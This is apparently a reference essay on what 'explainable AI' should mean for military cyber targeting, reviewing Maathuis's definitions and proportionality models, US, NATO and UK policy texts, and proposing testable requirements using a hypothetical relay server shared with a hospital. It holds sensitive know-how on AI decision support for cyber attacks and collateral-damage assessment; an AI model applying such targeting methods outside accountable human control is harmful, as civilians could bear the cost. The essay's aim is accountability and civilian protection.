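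Training with a particular system is harder in cyber targeting than Wood's dog comparison suggests. A handler can see what the dog does, but an analyst may never learn whether a recommendation was right. If US Cyber Command frequently replaces its models, its analysts will also have to start learning again each time.

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes a civilian example of gradual training. Researchers working in a security operations centre built an AI companion to gather evidence and draft reports. They used it for their own work first, then offered it to experienced analysts for four months. The analysts received a briefing on its abilities and limitations, could choose whether to use it, and kept control of the final decision. This follows Wood's advice quite closely, although the briefing also covered which data the companion could access.

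Wood's case is much stronger for fast operations, such as Pouw and Pijpers's example of malware that chooses its own targets. Nobody can read an explanation of its decisions before it acts, and a list of every possible decision, written in advance, would be too long to use. The commander instead needs to know how the malware behaved in tests.

Putting a person in the loop does not necessarily solve the problem of speed. *From Text to Trust* (2025) cites research showing that AI suggestions can make people under time pressure decide faster but less accurately. At a US congressional hearing in September 2026, reported by Military Times, the AI-governance researcher Anna Mysyshyn said "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She warned that the person approving a decision may lack the time, information or ability to challenge the system.

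Speed also affects which options a commander sees. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026) describes an AI highlighting one building while aircraft have only minutes of fuel left. The commander could receive an excellent explanation of why the system chose that building and still not know which alternatives it had left out. For the relay server, an omitted alternative might be a router that carries no hospital traffic.

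### Reasons for a planner who must justify a decision

Wood gives too little weight to people who have to defend a recommendation. A dog handler can tell a commander that his dog is usually right, but Holder and Wang's planner has to explain why a particular part of a network matters. A planner who proposes the relay server likewise needs evidence about that server, not just the system's success rate on others.

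Wood could reply that these reasons should come from intelligence, so the model need not be explained. As with the commander's legal duties, intelligence can supply reasons for the server's military role, but not for a forecast of the hospital's losses that the planner cannot reproduce without the software.

The type of decision support also matters. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systems that process intelligence from those that nominate targets. The first kind can take over analytical work, while the second may let people hand over the moral and legal burden of deciding whom or what to attack. An explanation could make that burden easier to hand over by giving the planner a ready-made justification to repeat to the commander.

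Researchers have tried to counter such passive acceptance with cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can accept advice. Mishra and colleagues report that it reduces over-reliance but takes more effort. A planner could write her own assessment of the relay server before opening the system's explanation, then explain any differences between the two when she briefs the commander. Deliberate targeting may leave enough time for this, but an operation that lasts seconds does not.

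## The definitions military bodies and researchers have proposed

An armed force has to define "explainable" before it can test explanations on its own staff or buy software that supplies them. Maathuis wrote a definition for military cyber operations in 2022, when she knew of no earlier one. She may well have been the first to define the term for this use, but other researchers had already worked on the subject, designing the simulated junior analyst for cyber protection teams in 2021.

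### Explainable AI as a field of research

Maathuis did not find "explainable" in the Oxford and Cambridge dictionaries, so she looked up "explanation", which can mean a reason, a fact or an excuse, and kept the first two meanings. She defines explainable AI in the cyber military domain as a sub-field of AI that deals with methods and technologies that provide "reasons and facts for the functional mechanism, decisions, and results" of AI systems in military cyber use. She wanted her definition to be consistent with those of DARPA, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, and Doran and colleagues, although those three disagree. For example, DARPA judged an explanation by its effect on the user, while Doran and colleagues wanted the system to produce its own line of reasoning.

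Maathuis then reduces the definition to agents who use tools to produce actions. The agents are the people involved, whom she divides into stakeholders and an audience. Stakeholders regulate and certify the AI, build and maintain it, or manage its use. The audience is end users and anyone else who takes part in the stakeholders' work. The tools are an AI model and an interface, as in DARPA's design, and the actions are the explanations the interface generates. Most of the questions she wants the interface to answer also resemble DARPA's.

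In her example, the stakeholders build an explainable cyber weapon that assesses an engagement's expected collateral damage and military advantage. It displays to military decision makers whether the engagement would be proportional, and they can query the reasons. For the relay server, the weapon might output "disproportional" and list the expected harm to the hospital as the reason. The ICRC holds that people must make this determination themselves, so a commander could not simply adopt the weapon's output.

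The scheme's audience and stakeholders also overlap in this example, since military decision makers are the audience and Maathuis lists cyber military decision makers among the stakeholders. A commander who helped specify the system will need a different explanation from one who first sees it during an operation, so anyone testing the system would have to decide which of them to test it on.

Maathuis proposes three measures for evaluating explanations:

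- Suitability, sufficiency and fidelity: the explanation fits its purpose, contains enough and represents what the system did.
- Effectiveness: stakeholders and audience find it clear, useful and understandable.
- Performance: it improves people's beliefs about the system, and perhaps their competence, without slowing the system down.

These measures add fidelity and speed, which the definition leaves out. DARPA had excluded speed from its own evaluation. Maathuis does not give a scale or a pass mark for any of the measures, and none directly assesses whether people make better decisions about targets.

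The definition names a field of research, so nobody can use it to decide whether a given output counts as explained. Suppose a supplier's software recommends the relay server and adds one true fact that contributed to the score, the volume of air-defence traffic. This fits the definition's wording because it gives a fact for a result. A log of every calculation would also fit, though no commander could read it. A contracting officer who copied the definition into a contract would have no grounds for rejecting either output.

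Only the word "cyber" ties the definition to cyberspace. If "medical" replaced "cyber military", it would define explainable AI for hospitals. Maathuis discusses distinctive features of the domain, including dual-use systems and effects that cross borders, as reasons for wanting explanations and as challenges in producing them, but the definition does not require an explanation to cover them.

The definition's breadth is still useful. Because it includes mechanisms, decisions and results, it covers explanations of both how a model ranks servers in general and why it ranked a particular server first. It also treats the use of explanations as part of the field, so a study of how a legal adviser reads an explanation would belong as much as a new algorithm.

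### Responsible, trustworthy and human-centred AI

Maathuis later defined three broader terms for military cyber operations, and each definition again begins by calling its subject a sub-field of AI. *On the Road to Designing Responsible AI Systems in Military Cyber Operations* (2022) defines responsible AI as integrating legal and socio-ethical principles, norms and values into the design, development, deployment and use of AI. Maathuis kept the division into stakeholders and audience and added ethicists to the stakeholders. The questions about the model are now what it is allowed to do and what it is right for it to do.

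A system can resolve the question about permission without explaining anything. For example, a filter could remove every known hospital server from the recommendations without anyone needing to know why the model had ranked those servers highly. But the filter would miss the relay server unless somebody had recorded that the hospital depended on it.

In *Towards Trustworthy AI-Based Military Cyber Operations* (2024), Maathuis defined trustworthy AI in similar terms and explicitly included building and using cyber weapons. She treats explainable AI as a way to achieve transparency, one of eight values including security, privacy and fairness. Her example is intelligent malware that degrades an adversary's communication lines. She suggests including LIME and SHAP, the two attribution methods, to make the malware more transparent.

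This is more concrete than the 2022 definition, but naming a method does not show that its explanations are good enough. El-Mahmoud and colleagues found that LIME and SHAP could rank features quite differently for the same neural network. A developer who installed both would have followed the suggestion but might get conflicting explanations.

In *Human-Centred AI in Military Cyber Operations* (2024), Maathuis defines human-centred AI as AI designed and used with human needs, reasoning, input, control and feedback at the centre. When she applies this definition to proportionality, the needs are the military objectives, the reasoning is the weighing of harm against advantage, and the input includes the target's location and the cyber weapon's characteristics. She also cites her 2023 framework for human-centred explainable AI in military cyber operations.

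Her earlier definition covered only the information a system gives people. The human-centred definition also emphasises input and feedback, so an analyst who knows about the hospital should be able to add that information to the system. DARPA had treated this ability as optional.

These definitions shift from focusing on explanation to treating it as one tool among several. There is good reason for this shift, since even a faithful explanation does not make an unlawful recommendation lawful. But the broader definitions still rely on explanations for transparency, and none specifies when an explanation is sufficient.

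### What "explainable" meant in the proportionality models

Maathuis and her co-authors have also built several models that assess proportionality. These show what explainability has meant in working software. The earliest was designed for cyber operations, while the later ones cover military operations generally.

The cyber model in *Decision support model for effects estimation and proportionality assessment for targeting* (Maathuis, Pieters and van den Berg, 2020) uses fuzzy logic. It draws on five real cases, including Stuxnet and NotPetya, and on interviews with forty military commanders from the Netherlands, Germany and the United States. The model has three layers. It estimates an operation's effects from 11 input variables, classifies them, and then advises whether engaging the target would be disproportional.

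Each input belongs to one or more categories by degree. If a category starts at *l*, peaks at *m* and ends at *h*, the degree to which a value *x* belongs to it is

$$\mu(x) = \max\left(\min\left(\frac{x-l}{m-l},\ \frac{h-x}{h-m}\right),\ 0\right)$$

A target's vulnerability, for example, has three categories. The lowest covers values from 0 to 0.38 and the middle one covers values from 0.31 to 0.69, with the degree of membership in each peaking at the midpoint. A vulnerability of 0.35 therefore belongs to the lowest category to a degree of 0.16 and to the middle one to a degree of 0.21. If-then rules combine such values. One rule predicts no effects on civilian systems if the target is not connected to them or to the internet.

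Anyone with the equations can check this arithmetic and spot oddities in it. As printed, for example, the equations put a vulnerability of exactly 0 or exactly 1 in no category. This is an advantage of a readable model. But a reader cannot tell from the equations whether 0.31 was a sensible place for the middle category to start, or whether military advantage can be reduced to a number. One of the commanders described estimating that advantage as a matter of "the feeling of knowing the opponent".

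Four military-technical experts evaluated the model in a one-day focus group in April 2019, using fictional operations against a suicide drone and a cargo ship. The design requirements included structure, adaptability and similarity to conventional military methods, but not explainability. Maathuis first called the model explainable AI in her 2022 article. The label is reasonable for a set of readable rules, but an evaluation with four experts and two cases could not show whether commanders in general would understand them.

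*Hybrid AI Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Scharringa, 2025) describes a model combining fuzzy rules with a neural network that learns where the categories should lie. An example rule labels an attack highly disproportional if it would cause few injuries but many deaths, damage civilian objects and bring very little military advantage. "Explainable" again means people can read the rules.

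Maathuis and Scharringa built four versions of the model, which differed in the number of possible verdicts and in whether psychological damage counted as harm. The most accurate version, which had two verdicts and did not count psychological damage, was right 72% of the time, and the least accurate 61%. They say the model improved both accuracy and explainability, but all three of their measures assess how correct its predictions are. They leave a user interface to future work, so under Maathuis's own 2022 scheme, the system has a model but not yet the interface that generates explanations.

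In 2026 Maathuis, in *Q-Learning Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations*, used reinforcement learning. The program considers injuries, deaths, damage to objects and military advantage. Injuries, deaths and advantage can each be low, medium or high, and damage to objects is either present or absent, which gives 3 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 54 possible cases. For each case it answers "proportional" or "disproportional", and it earns 10 points if it matches an expert rule and loses 10 if it does not. It stores a value *Q* for each answer *a* in each case *s*, and updates the value after every attempt:

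$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here *r* is the reward, *s′* is the next case, *α* sets how fast the program learns and *γ* sets how much future rewards count. After training, the program agreed with the expert rules in all 54 cases.

This perfect score shows that the program learned the table of rules it was trained on. The test included no case outside the table, so a list of the 54 answers would have scored just as well. Maathuis presents confusion matrices, which count right and wrong answers, as an aid to "clear interpretability". They show how often the program agreed with the experts but not why it gave a particular answer.

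The stored values would not help a commander much either. The program draws cases at random, so its answer does not affect which case comes next. Once training has fully settled, the right answer should therefore be worth 20 points more than the wrong one in every case, whether the case is an obvious massacre or one that divided the experts.

Maathuis's *System Dynamics Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations*, from the same year, uses a table of 54 rules directly. The model draws a case at random, looks up the verdict and adds it to a running total, which shows how verdicts accumulate over many engagements. Maathuis calls it "highly interpretable" because a reader can trace every verdict to a row in the table. She tested it with simulations and statistical analysis, not with users. Counting psychological harm raised the share of disproportional verdicts from 37.0% to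 44.4%, which are the shares in the two versions of the table (20 and 24 of 54 cases).

The row is a completely faithful explanation of any single verdict, but it does not include the expert's reason for the rule. That reason matters because the two 2026 models disagree. Both classify 20 cases as disproportional based on physical harm alone. With psychological harm included, the Q-learning model classifies 22 as disproportional and the system dynamics model 24, so at least two cases receive different verdicts. A commander facing one of those cases could find the row behind each verdict and still not know which to follow.

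Maathuis also writes that higher military advantage moves the system dynamics model's verdict towards disproportional, which reverses the legal rule. This may be a slip, and it concerns a diagram of possible extensions, not the table. A legal adviser could still catch it by reading the description, but such an error would be much harder to find in a neural network.

Maathuis's *Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations with Cellular Automation* also starts from rule tables, and her *Agent-Based Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations* presents another model. Readable rules are a sound basis for explanation, especially by Rudin's standard. But the tests of the hybrid, Q-learning and system dynamics models measured accuracy or simulated behaviour, not whether a commander understood a verdict or could recognise a wrong one. Those three models also take the levels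 of harm as given, and a readable rule that starts from "civilian deaths: low" does not show how "low" was determined. The 2020 cyber model estimates an operation's effects, but from inputs that someone must supply, such as the target's connections to civilian systems. For the relay server, the connection to the hospital may be the hardest input to obtain.

### How official texts describe it

Governments and NATO have adopted principles and policies for military AI that cover far more than cyber operations. They use several different words for what people should be able to understand:

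| Text | Main terms | What they apply to |
|---|---|---|
| US ethical principles, 2020 | Traceable | The technology, how developers built it and how it operates |
| NATO AI strategy, 2021 | Explainability and traceability | AI applications |
| UK defence AI principles, 2022 | Understanding | AI systems and their outputs |
| US Directive 3000.09, 2023 | Transparent, auditable, explainable | Technologies and data sources in weapon systems |
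| Political Declaration, 2023 | Transparent and auditable | Methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation |
| US AI strategy, January 2026 | "Interpretable results", once | One project on deterrence |
| US presidential memorandum, June 2026 | Robust, steerable, controllable | AI systems in national security use |

"Traceable" is one of five American principles, with responsible, equitable, reliable and governable. It means that people should be able to reconstruct a decision afterwards, and that relevant personnel should have an appropriate understanding of the technology. NATO combined explainability and traceability in one principle, which, according to Sullivan's Lieber Institute article, required AI to "be appropriately understandable and transparent". The word "appropriately" allows for a commander and an engineer needing different explanations, but it also lets each member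 state decide how much explanation is enough.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States and other countries adopted in 2023, does not mention explainability. Sullivan objects that its commitment to transparent and auditable methods covers the parts that go into a model but not the model itself. A contractor could document every source of training data, and the analyst might still not know why the relay server scored 0.70. The Declaration does ask states to train people to understand what their systems can and cannot do, which is close to Wood's view that operators need training more than explanations.

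The British principle puts more weight on design. *Managing Expectations* (Mohan, 2022), a review of explainable AI in the military, reports that the UK Ministry of Defence wanted mechanisms for understanding AI to be an explicit part of a system's design throughout its life. In a later directive, JSP 936, the ministry turned its AI principles into requirements for the teams that develop and use the technology. These requirements are easier to enforce than a general aspiration, but a team still has to decide what a particular user must understand.

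Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), comes closer to requiring explainability than the other American texts. It calls for technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can audit and explain. But it does not apply to autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities, so an officer who wanted an explainable system for recommending the relay server could borrow the directive's wording but could not rely on it as a rule.

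### What changed in 2026

The department, which now calls itself the Department of War, issued a new AI strategy on 9 January 2026. The strategy does not contain the words "traceable" or "explainable". Under the heading of responsible AI, the Department of War (2026) called for models without ideological "tuning" and without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. It also said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

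The strategy did not repeal the 2020 principles. It ordered the department's Chief Digital and AI Office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the new directives, so the principles could survive, change or lose practical importance. It also set up a board that can waive non-statutory requirements. The board could presumably waive non-statutory requirements for explanations, though the strategy does not say it should.

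The department also wants to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, which may affect explanations sooner. Staff would have to test each new model's explanations, and doing so with analysts, advisers and commanders within a month would be difficult. The strategy does not require such tests.

Directive 3000.09 stayed in force for the time being. In March, the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed January 2023 as the date of the directive's most recent update. On 5 June, President Trump signed a memorandum that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, gave the department 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews after that. The deadline for the update therefore fell in early September.

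The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), a summary of the memorandum, calls for systems that are "robust, steerable, controllable" and for clear lines of accountability. These properties differ from explainability. A commander can steer a system away from the relay server, or switch it off, without knowing why it recommended the server. She can also be accountable for a decision she did not understand.

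Sullivan had already seen a retreat from explainability in 2024, when NATO's revised AI strategy kept the original principles but set no goals for explainability. He thought the likely causes were the success of generative AI, which encouraged developers to build first and explain later, and a belief that the best-performing models are the hardest to explain. The American texts of 2026 fit his account, although they cite speed and military advantage and do not argue against explanations.

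### Why nobody has settled on a definition

Researchers have documented some of the reasons why the definitions differ. Maathuis pointed out that AI research had no agreed definition for the military to adopt. Mohan found that, after DARPA announced its programme, technical and non-technical researchers developed or interpreted explainable AI in their own ways. Some treated it as a kind of computer model and others as a set of good practices. She described the research as fragmented and concentrated in a few parts of the world.

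Armed forces also want explanations for different purposes. Mohan reports that the Swedish Defence Research Agency wanted explanations to help users form mental models, let specialists learn from an AI system's hidden tactics, help developers find faults and improve compliance with the rules of war. The Indian Navy worried that senior officers would not adopt systems they did not trust. An explanation that helped a developer find a fault could well reduce an officer's trust, so one test of explanations would not serve both aims.

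Maathuis and colleagues wrote in 2020 that forces design and develop cyber operations in secret, which leaves researchers with few datasets. Without shared cases, teams that define explainable AI differently have little chance to compare their definitions on the same target.

The other likely causes are inferences. One is that the official texts have to cover everything from aircraft maintenance to weapons. A broad phrase such as "appropriately understandable" is easier to apply to all of these, and easier for many governments to accept, than a requirement written for the relay server. The texts differ in wording, but they do not show that governments ever tried and failed to agree on a definition for cyber operations.

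The specialist literature may also be too small to produce agreement. Maathuis wrote all four of the definitions for military cyber operations described here, reusing much of the same framework. A definition normally improves when other people apply it, find cases where it works badly and propose alternatives. *Collateral Damage Assessment Model for AI System Target Engagement in Military Operations* (2025) calls research on a neighbouring subject, attacking AI systems by non-physical means, "underexplored".

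Secrecy could mislead outsiders as well as slow them down, because a cyber command may have a precise internal definition, with tests and pass marks, that it has never published. Outsiders can conclude from public sources only that there is no publicly agreed definition. Even allies with good internal definitions might be unable to compare them if the tests revealed what their systems can do.

States disagree over which cyber operations legally count as attacks and whether data legally count as objects. This probably makes a common definition even harder to reach, because it gives governments reason to ask for different explanations. They could still agree on how to test whether an explanation is faithful to the model, because such a test does not depend on the law.

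Autonomous weapons are a useful comparison. The United States has had its own official definitions since 2012, but the Congressional Research Service reports that international forums still have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says that people routinely confuse the terms, including the newer "agentic warfare". If one major military defined explainability for cyber operations, others would not necessarily adopt its definition.

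The technology has also changed since DARPA and Maathuis wrote their definitions. DARPA's typical classifier labeled inputs such as videos. The Department of War now plans to use AI agents for decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. CSIS argues that the software running this sequence should itself count as a weapon system. That would bring some targeting software under the rules for weapons, but Directive 3000.09 would still not cover cyber operations unless the department also removed their exemption.

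With agents, it is less clear what an explanation has to explain. Suppose one agent searches intelligence reports, another maps network connections and a third ranks the targets. The ranking agent might explain faithfully why it put the relay server first, even though the searching agent had used search terms that missed the only report about the hospital. Maathuis's phrase "decisions, and results" is broad enough to include the choice of search terms. But an agent may make thousands of such choices, and neither her definition nor the official texts specify which ones a commander needs explained.

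## What a working definition would need to cover

A contracting officer can reject a poor explanation only if the contract contains a requirement she can test. *From Quality Properties to Practice* (2026), a study of how developers word explanation requirements for software in general, argues that these requirements must remain verifiable even though they describe communication with users. For example, anyone can check whether a system gives the date of every traffic record it used, but a requirement to "explain the recommendation clearly" is too vague to enforce.

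*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) compares four definitions of an explanation from software engineering. The definitions have much the same elements, such as what is being explained, who needs to understand it, the context and the goal. The paper combines them and adds that the information must be provably correct and must measurably help the reader. A definition for cyber targeting can start from these elements, but it also has to account for old data, deception and secrecy.

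### Eight requirements and their tests

Most of these tests need fictional networks, where the testers know the right answers.

1. The object explained. The explanation should cover the recommendation, the evidence behind it and the forecast of effects, because a sound account of one can hide a mistake in another. Testers can plant one error in each of several cases, such as a wrong ranking, a false report or a missing connection, and ask the staff which part is wrong.

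2. The audience and its questions. The analyst has to judge whether the claim about the server is true, the legal adviser whether an attack would be lawful, and the commander whether to act. *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (2019) points out that nothing has a single, unique explanation, so the three can receive different versions that are all correct. Testers can ask each person her own question, mark the answer, and check that the versions do not contradict one another.

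3. A minimum fidelity to the model. If the stated reasons are not the real ones, the staff will misjudge the next recommendation. An explanation implies what the model would do if certain facts were different, so testers can change those facts in realistic records, run the model again and count how often the explanation was right.

4. The sources, age and reliability of the data. A faithful explanation can rest on outdated or planted evidence. Testers can include old records, false traffic and two reports that rely on the same intercept, then see whether analysts notice. Some deception will fool everyone, but the explanation should at least show when a claim depends on a single source that the adversary could control.

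5. Uncertainty, and what would change the recommendation. The commander needs to know which doubts could reverse her decision. Of the recommendations to which the system gives 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct. Testers can also alter the fact that supposedly matters most and see whether the recommendation changes.

6. Timing and updates. An explanation that arrives after the decision cannot improve it, and a target can change after approval. Testers can move the air-defence unit's traffic in the middle of an exercise and record whether the commander hears about it before the force acts.

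7. A record for later review. An investigator may need to know what the system produced and what people did with it. Testers can give the record to someone who took no part and ask her to reconstruct the decision. She should also be able to run the same version of the model on the same data and get the same result, or a similar one if the model's output varies from run to run.

8. Secrecy. The explanation may leave out a source or a detail of a cyber tool, but it has to show that something is missing and how much depends on it. At least one person who answers for the decision must be able to see everything. Testers can give one adviser the reduced version and another the full one. If the two reach different conclusions, the reduced version left out something that mattered.

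Civil aviation guidance already covers several of these ideas. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines explainability as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information, with appropriate detail and timing, on how an AI application produces its results. EASA's *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* considers an explanation relevant if the recipient can use it to assess whether a decision is appropriate. It suggests including data sources, since different instrument readings may lead two pilots to disagree about the weather. It also calls for a measured level of confidence and a warning when the system is working outside the conditions it was designed for.

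EASA's requirements for records are detailed enough for a working definition to borrow. Under them, investigators should be able to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs and the system's interactions with its user. But the official safety investigations EASA has in mind aim to prevent accidents, not to establish responsibility. A military investigator may have to do both, so the targeting record should also show who saw which version of the explanation and who approved the operation.

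### How much fidelity is enough

Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, would let a service robot give the explanation its user is most likely to accept, even if it isn't the true one. For forensic work and compliance with rules, they want the real reasons. Targeting also needs the real reasons, because someone may have to defend the decision afterwards.

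They also distinguish between naming the features a model used and showing how it used them. Wood repeats an example from Rudin in which an image classifier produced two heatmaps for one picture of a dog, one showing the evidence for a Siberian husky and the other the evidence for a transverse flute. The heatmaps were very similar. A targeting staff could run the same check by asking for one explanation of why the relay server is a military target and another of why it is not. If both highlight the same traffic in the same way, the staff have learned which traffic the model used but not how it led to the model's conclusion.

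A minimum also needs a number and enough tests to support it. Suppose a force wants 95% confidence that at least 90% of a system's explanations are faithful. If the true share were *p*, the chance that *n* randomly chosen explanations would all pass is *p*ⁿ. The force therefore needs

$$0.9^{n} \le 0.05$$

which requires 29 tests without a failure. With one failure it needs 46 tests, and to show that 99% of explanations are faithful it needs 299 without any. The first two are manageable for one model. They become a burden if the force replaces its model every month.

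Someone also has to choose the 90% minimum. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) reports that each of the ministry's component organisations has nominated a Responsible AI Senior Officer. One of these officers could set the minimum and be accountable for it. A supplier should not, because it would be setting the pass mark for its own product.

### The relay server, explained to three people

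Suppose the ranking model scores the relay server on Monday, a second model forecasts the effects of disabling it for an hour, and the commander is considering an operation on Thursday. The analyst has time to check details, so she receives the technical version:

> The model recommends the relay server with a score of 0.70, against a threshold of 0.50. The score would fall below 0.50 without the traffic to the air-defence unit, or without the administrator account shared with a military network. The traffic records are from Monday morning. The account record is four months old and nobody has confirmed it since. An intelligence report also links the server to the unit, but it relies on the same intercepted message as the model. The unit could be sending false traffic. Nobody has tested the model on this provider's network. Could you find out whether the account is still in use and look for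 an independent source on the unit?

The legal adviser needs the server's military and civilian uses, the expected harm and the alternatives:

> The server carries messages for an air-defence unit and traffic for a hospital. The evidence of military use includes a secret source that you are not allowed to see. The senior intelligence officer has examined that source and considers it reliable. Without it, the other evidence would not support a recommendation. Disabling the server for an hour would probably interrupt the unit's messages for about 40 minutes. The hospital would lose contact with its blood bank unless its backup route works, and the system could not trace that route beyond a commercial provider. The system did not estimate harm to patients. Disabling the router beside the server would interrupt the unit's messages for about 15 minutes, and Monday's records show no hospital traffic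 there.

The commander receives the choice and the main doubts:

> The staff could disable the relay server on Thursday, which would interrupt an air-defence unit's messages for about 40 minutes. Our evidence that the unit uses the server is Monday's traffic records and one secret source, which you may ask to see. We do not know whether the hospital would keep contact with its blood bank. Disabling the router beside the server instead would interrupt the unit's messages for about 15 minutes, and we know of no hospital traffic on it. Either operation could end our own access to the unit's messages. It would be a reason to reconsider if the unit moves its traffic or if the hospital's backup depends on the server. The staff will report on both before you decide.

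Software could not reliably write all of this alone. The ranking model may have no data on the force's own surveillance, and a person had to notice that the intelligence report and the model relied on the same intercept. The commander still has to decide whether another 25 minutes of interruption is worth an unknown risk to the hospital.

If the unit moves its traffic on Wednesday, all three people should receive a notice that the recommendation is no longer valid. The record should keep Monday's versions, because an investigator would need to know what the staff believed at the time.

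*Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) simulates a similar case. A force plans to disable an air-defence network's command servers for an hour, which could also cut a hospital's data links. A human operator and an AI system assess proportionality together, with the AI supplying counterfactuals and confidence bounds. The simulated balance between military advantage and civilian harm is favourable for only 44% of the planning period, so the force delays the operation. This figure has little meaning outside the simulation, because the researchers chose the starting values and made military advantage depend partly on how much authority the AI had. The case still illustrates why a commander should not rely on one early assessment.

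### What a chart or a fluent rationale would leave out

An attribution chart for the relay server would show one bar each for the air-defence traffic, the shared account and the hospital traffic. A language model could instead write a persuasive paragraph about the server's military role.

| Requirement | Attribution chart | Fluent written rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Covers the score only | May cover everything, or seem to |
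| Audience | The same bars for everyone | Easy to adapt to each reader |
| Fidelity | Depends on the method; testers can measure it | Unknown until someone tests it |
| Data | No sources or dates | Only those the writer received and mentions |
| Uncertainty and change | Shows neither directly | May express doubt that nobody has measured |
| Timing | Quick to produce, but goes out of date | Quick to produce, but goes out of date |
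| Record | Preserves the bars, not the data or model version | Preserves the text, not the data or model version |
| Secrecy | A label may reveal a source, and removing it distorts the chart | May reveal a source or omit it without notice |

The chart's three bars clearly don't include an assessment of the hospital. The rationale is riskier because it can mention the hospital, the date and the alternatives and still misrepresent how the system reached its recommendation. Both can be useful parts of an explanation if the staff add the missing information and test the rest.

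### A candidate definition

The following wording is this reference's own synthesis, and no armed force or standards body has adopted it:

> An AI system is explainable for a cyber targeting decision if each person responsible for part of that decision can learn what the system recommends and why, in time to use that information. They must be able to learn which evidence and forecasts support the recommendation, how old, reliable and uncertain these are, and what would change the recommendation. The explanation must match what the system did at least as closely as a tested minimum that the force has set in advance. It must also be updated as the target changes, and show where secrecy has removed something that another accountable person can see. A record must allow a later reviewer to reconstruct the recommendation, the explanation and the decision.

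Maathuis (2022) defined a field of research. This wording instead describes a system in relation to a particular decision, so the same software can be explainable for one decision and not for another.

It is also weaker than the definition by Leue and colleagues in that it does not require provably correct information. They want explanations to follow from provably correct models of the system and its context, but acknowledge that complete correctness is a problem for models of the context. In cyber targeting, the context includes an enemy network that nobody has fully mapped. If the definition required proof, no forecast about the hospital could satisfy it. A tested minimum is achievable, but a force could set it too low and then call almost anything explainable.

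### Testing the definition on three systems

A rule-based tool satisfies the definition only if its users can examine the origin of its numbers as well as its rules. *Collateral Damage Assessment Model for AI System Target Engagement in Military Operations* describes a tool that calls for measures to reduce civilian harm when the probability of harm is at least 0.75 and its severity is "Severe". The tool easily meets the requirement for fidelity, because a reviewer can trace exactly which values triggered the rule. If it receives a probability of 0.74 for a severe disruption at the hospital, everyone can see why the rule does not apply, but the explanation does not show where 0.74 came from or how easily it could have been 0.76. Another of the tool's rules treats low data quality as a risk, which helps, but somebody still has to assess that quality.

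An opaque ranking model would meet the definition for some decisions. If its explanations reached the minimum fidelity in tests and the staff added the sources and dates, it could be explainable for the decision to examine the relay server more closely, which needs no forecast. It would not be explainable for the decision to attack, because it doesn't forecast the effect on the hospital. The force would need a separate forecast that met the same requirements, or evidence that people could check for themselves.

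A team of AI agents is the hardest case, because the agent that ranks the targets can explain itself faithfully even if another agent missed the only report about the hospital. The explanation therefore has to cover what the agents searched for and what they passed on to one another. If each agent explained its work faithfully 90% of the time, independently of the others, all the explanations would be faithful 73% of the time in a team of three and 35% of the time in a team of ten. The minimum therefore has to apply to the team's combined explanation, which testers could check by hiding a report about the hospital under an unusual name.

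Existing products combine different kinds of AI. Wood and colleagues describe Palantir's MetaConstellation, which uses some models to recognise objects in images and others to read text, and can alert users when conditions they have set are met. Palantir says users can also ask it questions about its recommendations in ordinary language. The answer might accurately reflect how one component worked but not another. The ICRC warns that when one system merges many steps that people used to perform, users may be left to decide only whether to trust it. To avoid this, the team of agents should stop at points where a person can examine the intermediate results, even though this loses some of the speed that made the agents attractive.

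### One definition or one for each phase

People need different things from an explanation at different phases of the targeting cycle. The evidence matters most during target development, and the forecast matters most during capabilities analysis. Shortly before the operation, a single sentence on whether anything has changed may be most useful. A force can keep one definition and vary the required levels by phase. This avoids the risk that a doubt the analyst raised in one phase disappears in the next, which could happen if each phase had its own definition.

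Frameworks that adapt requirements to context can help set those levels. *Context is Everything* (Meerveld and Lindelauf, 2025) presents the Military AI Responsibility Contextualisation (MARC) framework, which sorts military activity into 75 contexts by combining five domains (land, sea, air, space and cyberspace), five types of operation and three phases of conflict, from peace to high-intensity war. NATO's principles for AI, including explainability and traceability, apply in all of these contexts but need different interpretations.

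The paper's main example compares underwater vehicles with satellites. An underwater vehicle works with noisy, uncertain data and may have to identify a mine immediately, so its operator needs real-time explanations and confidence levels. Satellites follow predictable orbits, and their operators often have hours or days to decide how to avoid a collision, so they can use detailed audits before and after the decision.

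In the framework, the relay server falls under cyberspace, offensive operations without physical force and, if the two sides are at war, high-intensity conflict. This classification helps in deciding how much risk to accept, but it doesn't account for the phase of targeting or who reads the explanation. The analyst, the legal adviser and the commander are all in the same context but need different explanations. The classification can also be uncertain, since an operation against the server might cause physical harm at the hospital. Meerveld and Lindelauf acknowledge that the boundaries between contexts can be unclear and suggest combining contexts where necessary.

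Setting levels for eight requirements in 75 contexts would mean 600 separate decisions. A force would do better to start with a few common situations, such as deliberate targeting on a shared civilian network, and add others when experience shows they need different levels. Meerveld and Lindelauf recommend a database of military AI incidents, which could supply that experience.

### A threshold or a scale

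A contract needs a threshold because the officer has to accept or reject the product. A scale is better for comparing products and for showing a developer where to improve, but a high overall score can hide a serious weakness. A system that scored full marks on seven requirements and zero on data sources would average 87.5%, and its recommendations could still be based on last year's traffic. Setting a separate minimum for each requirement prevents this.

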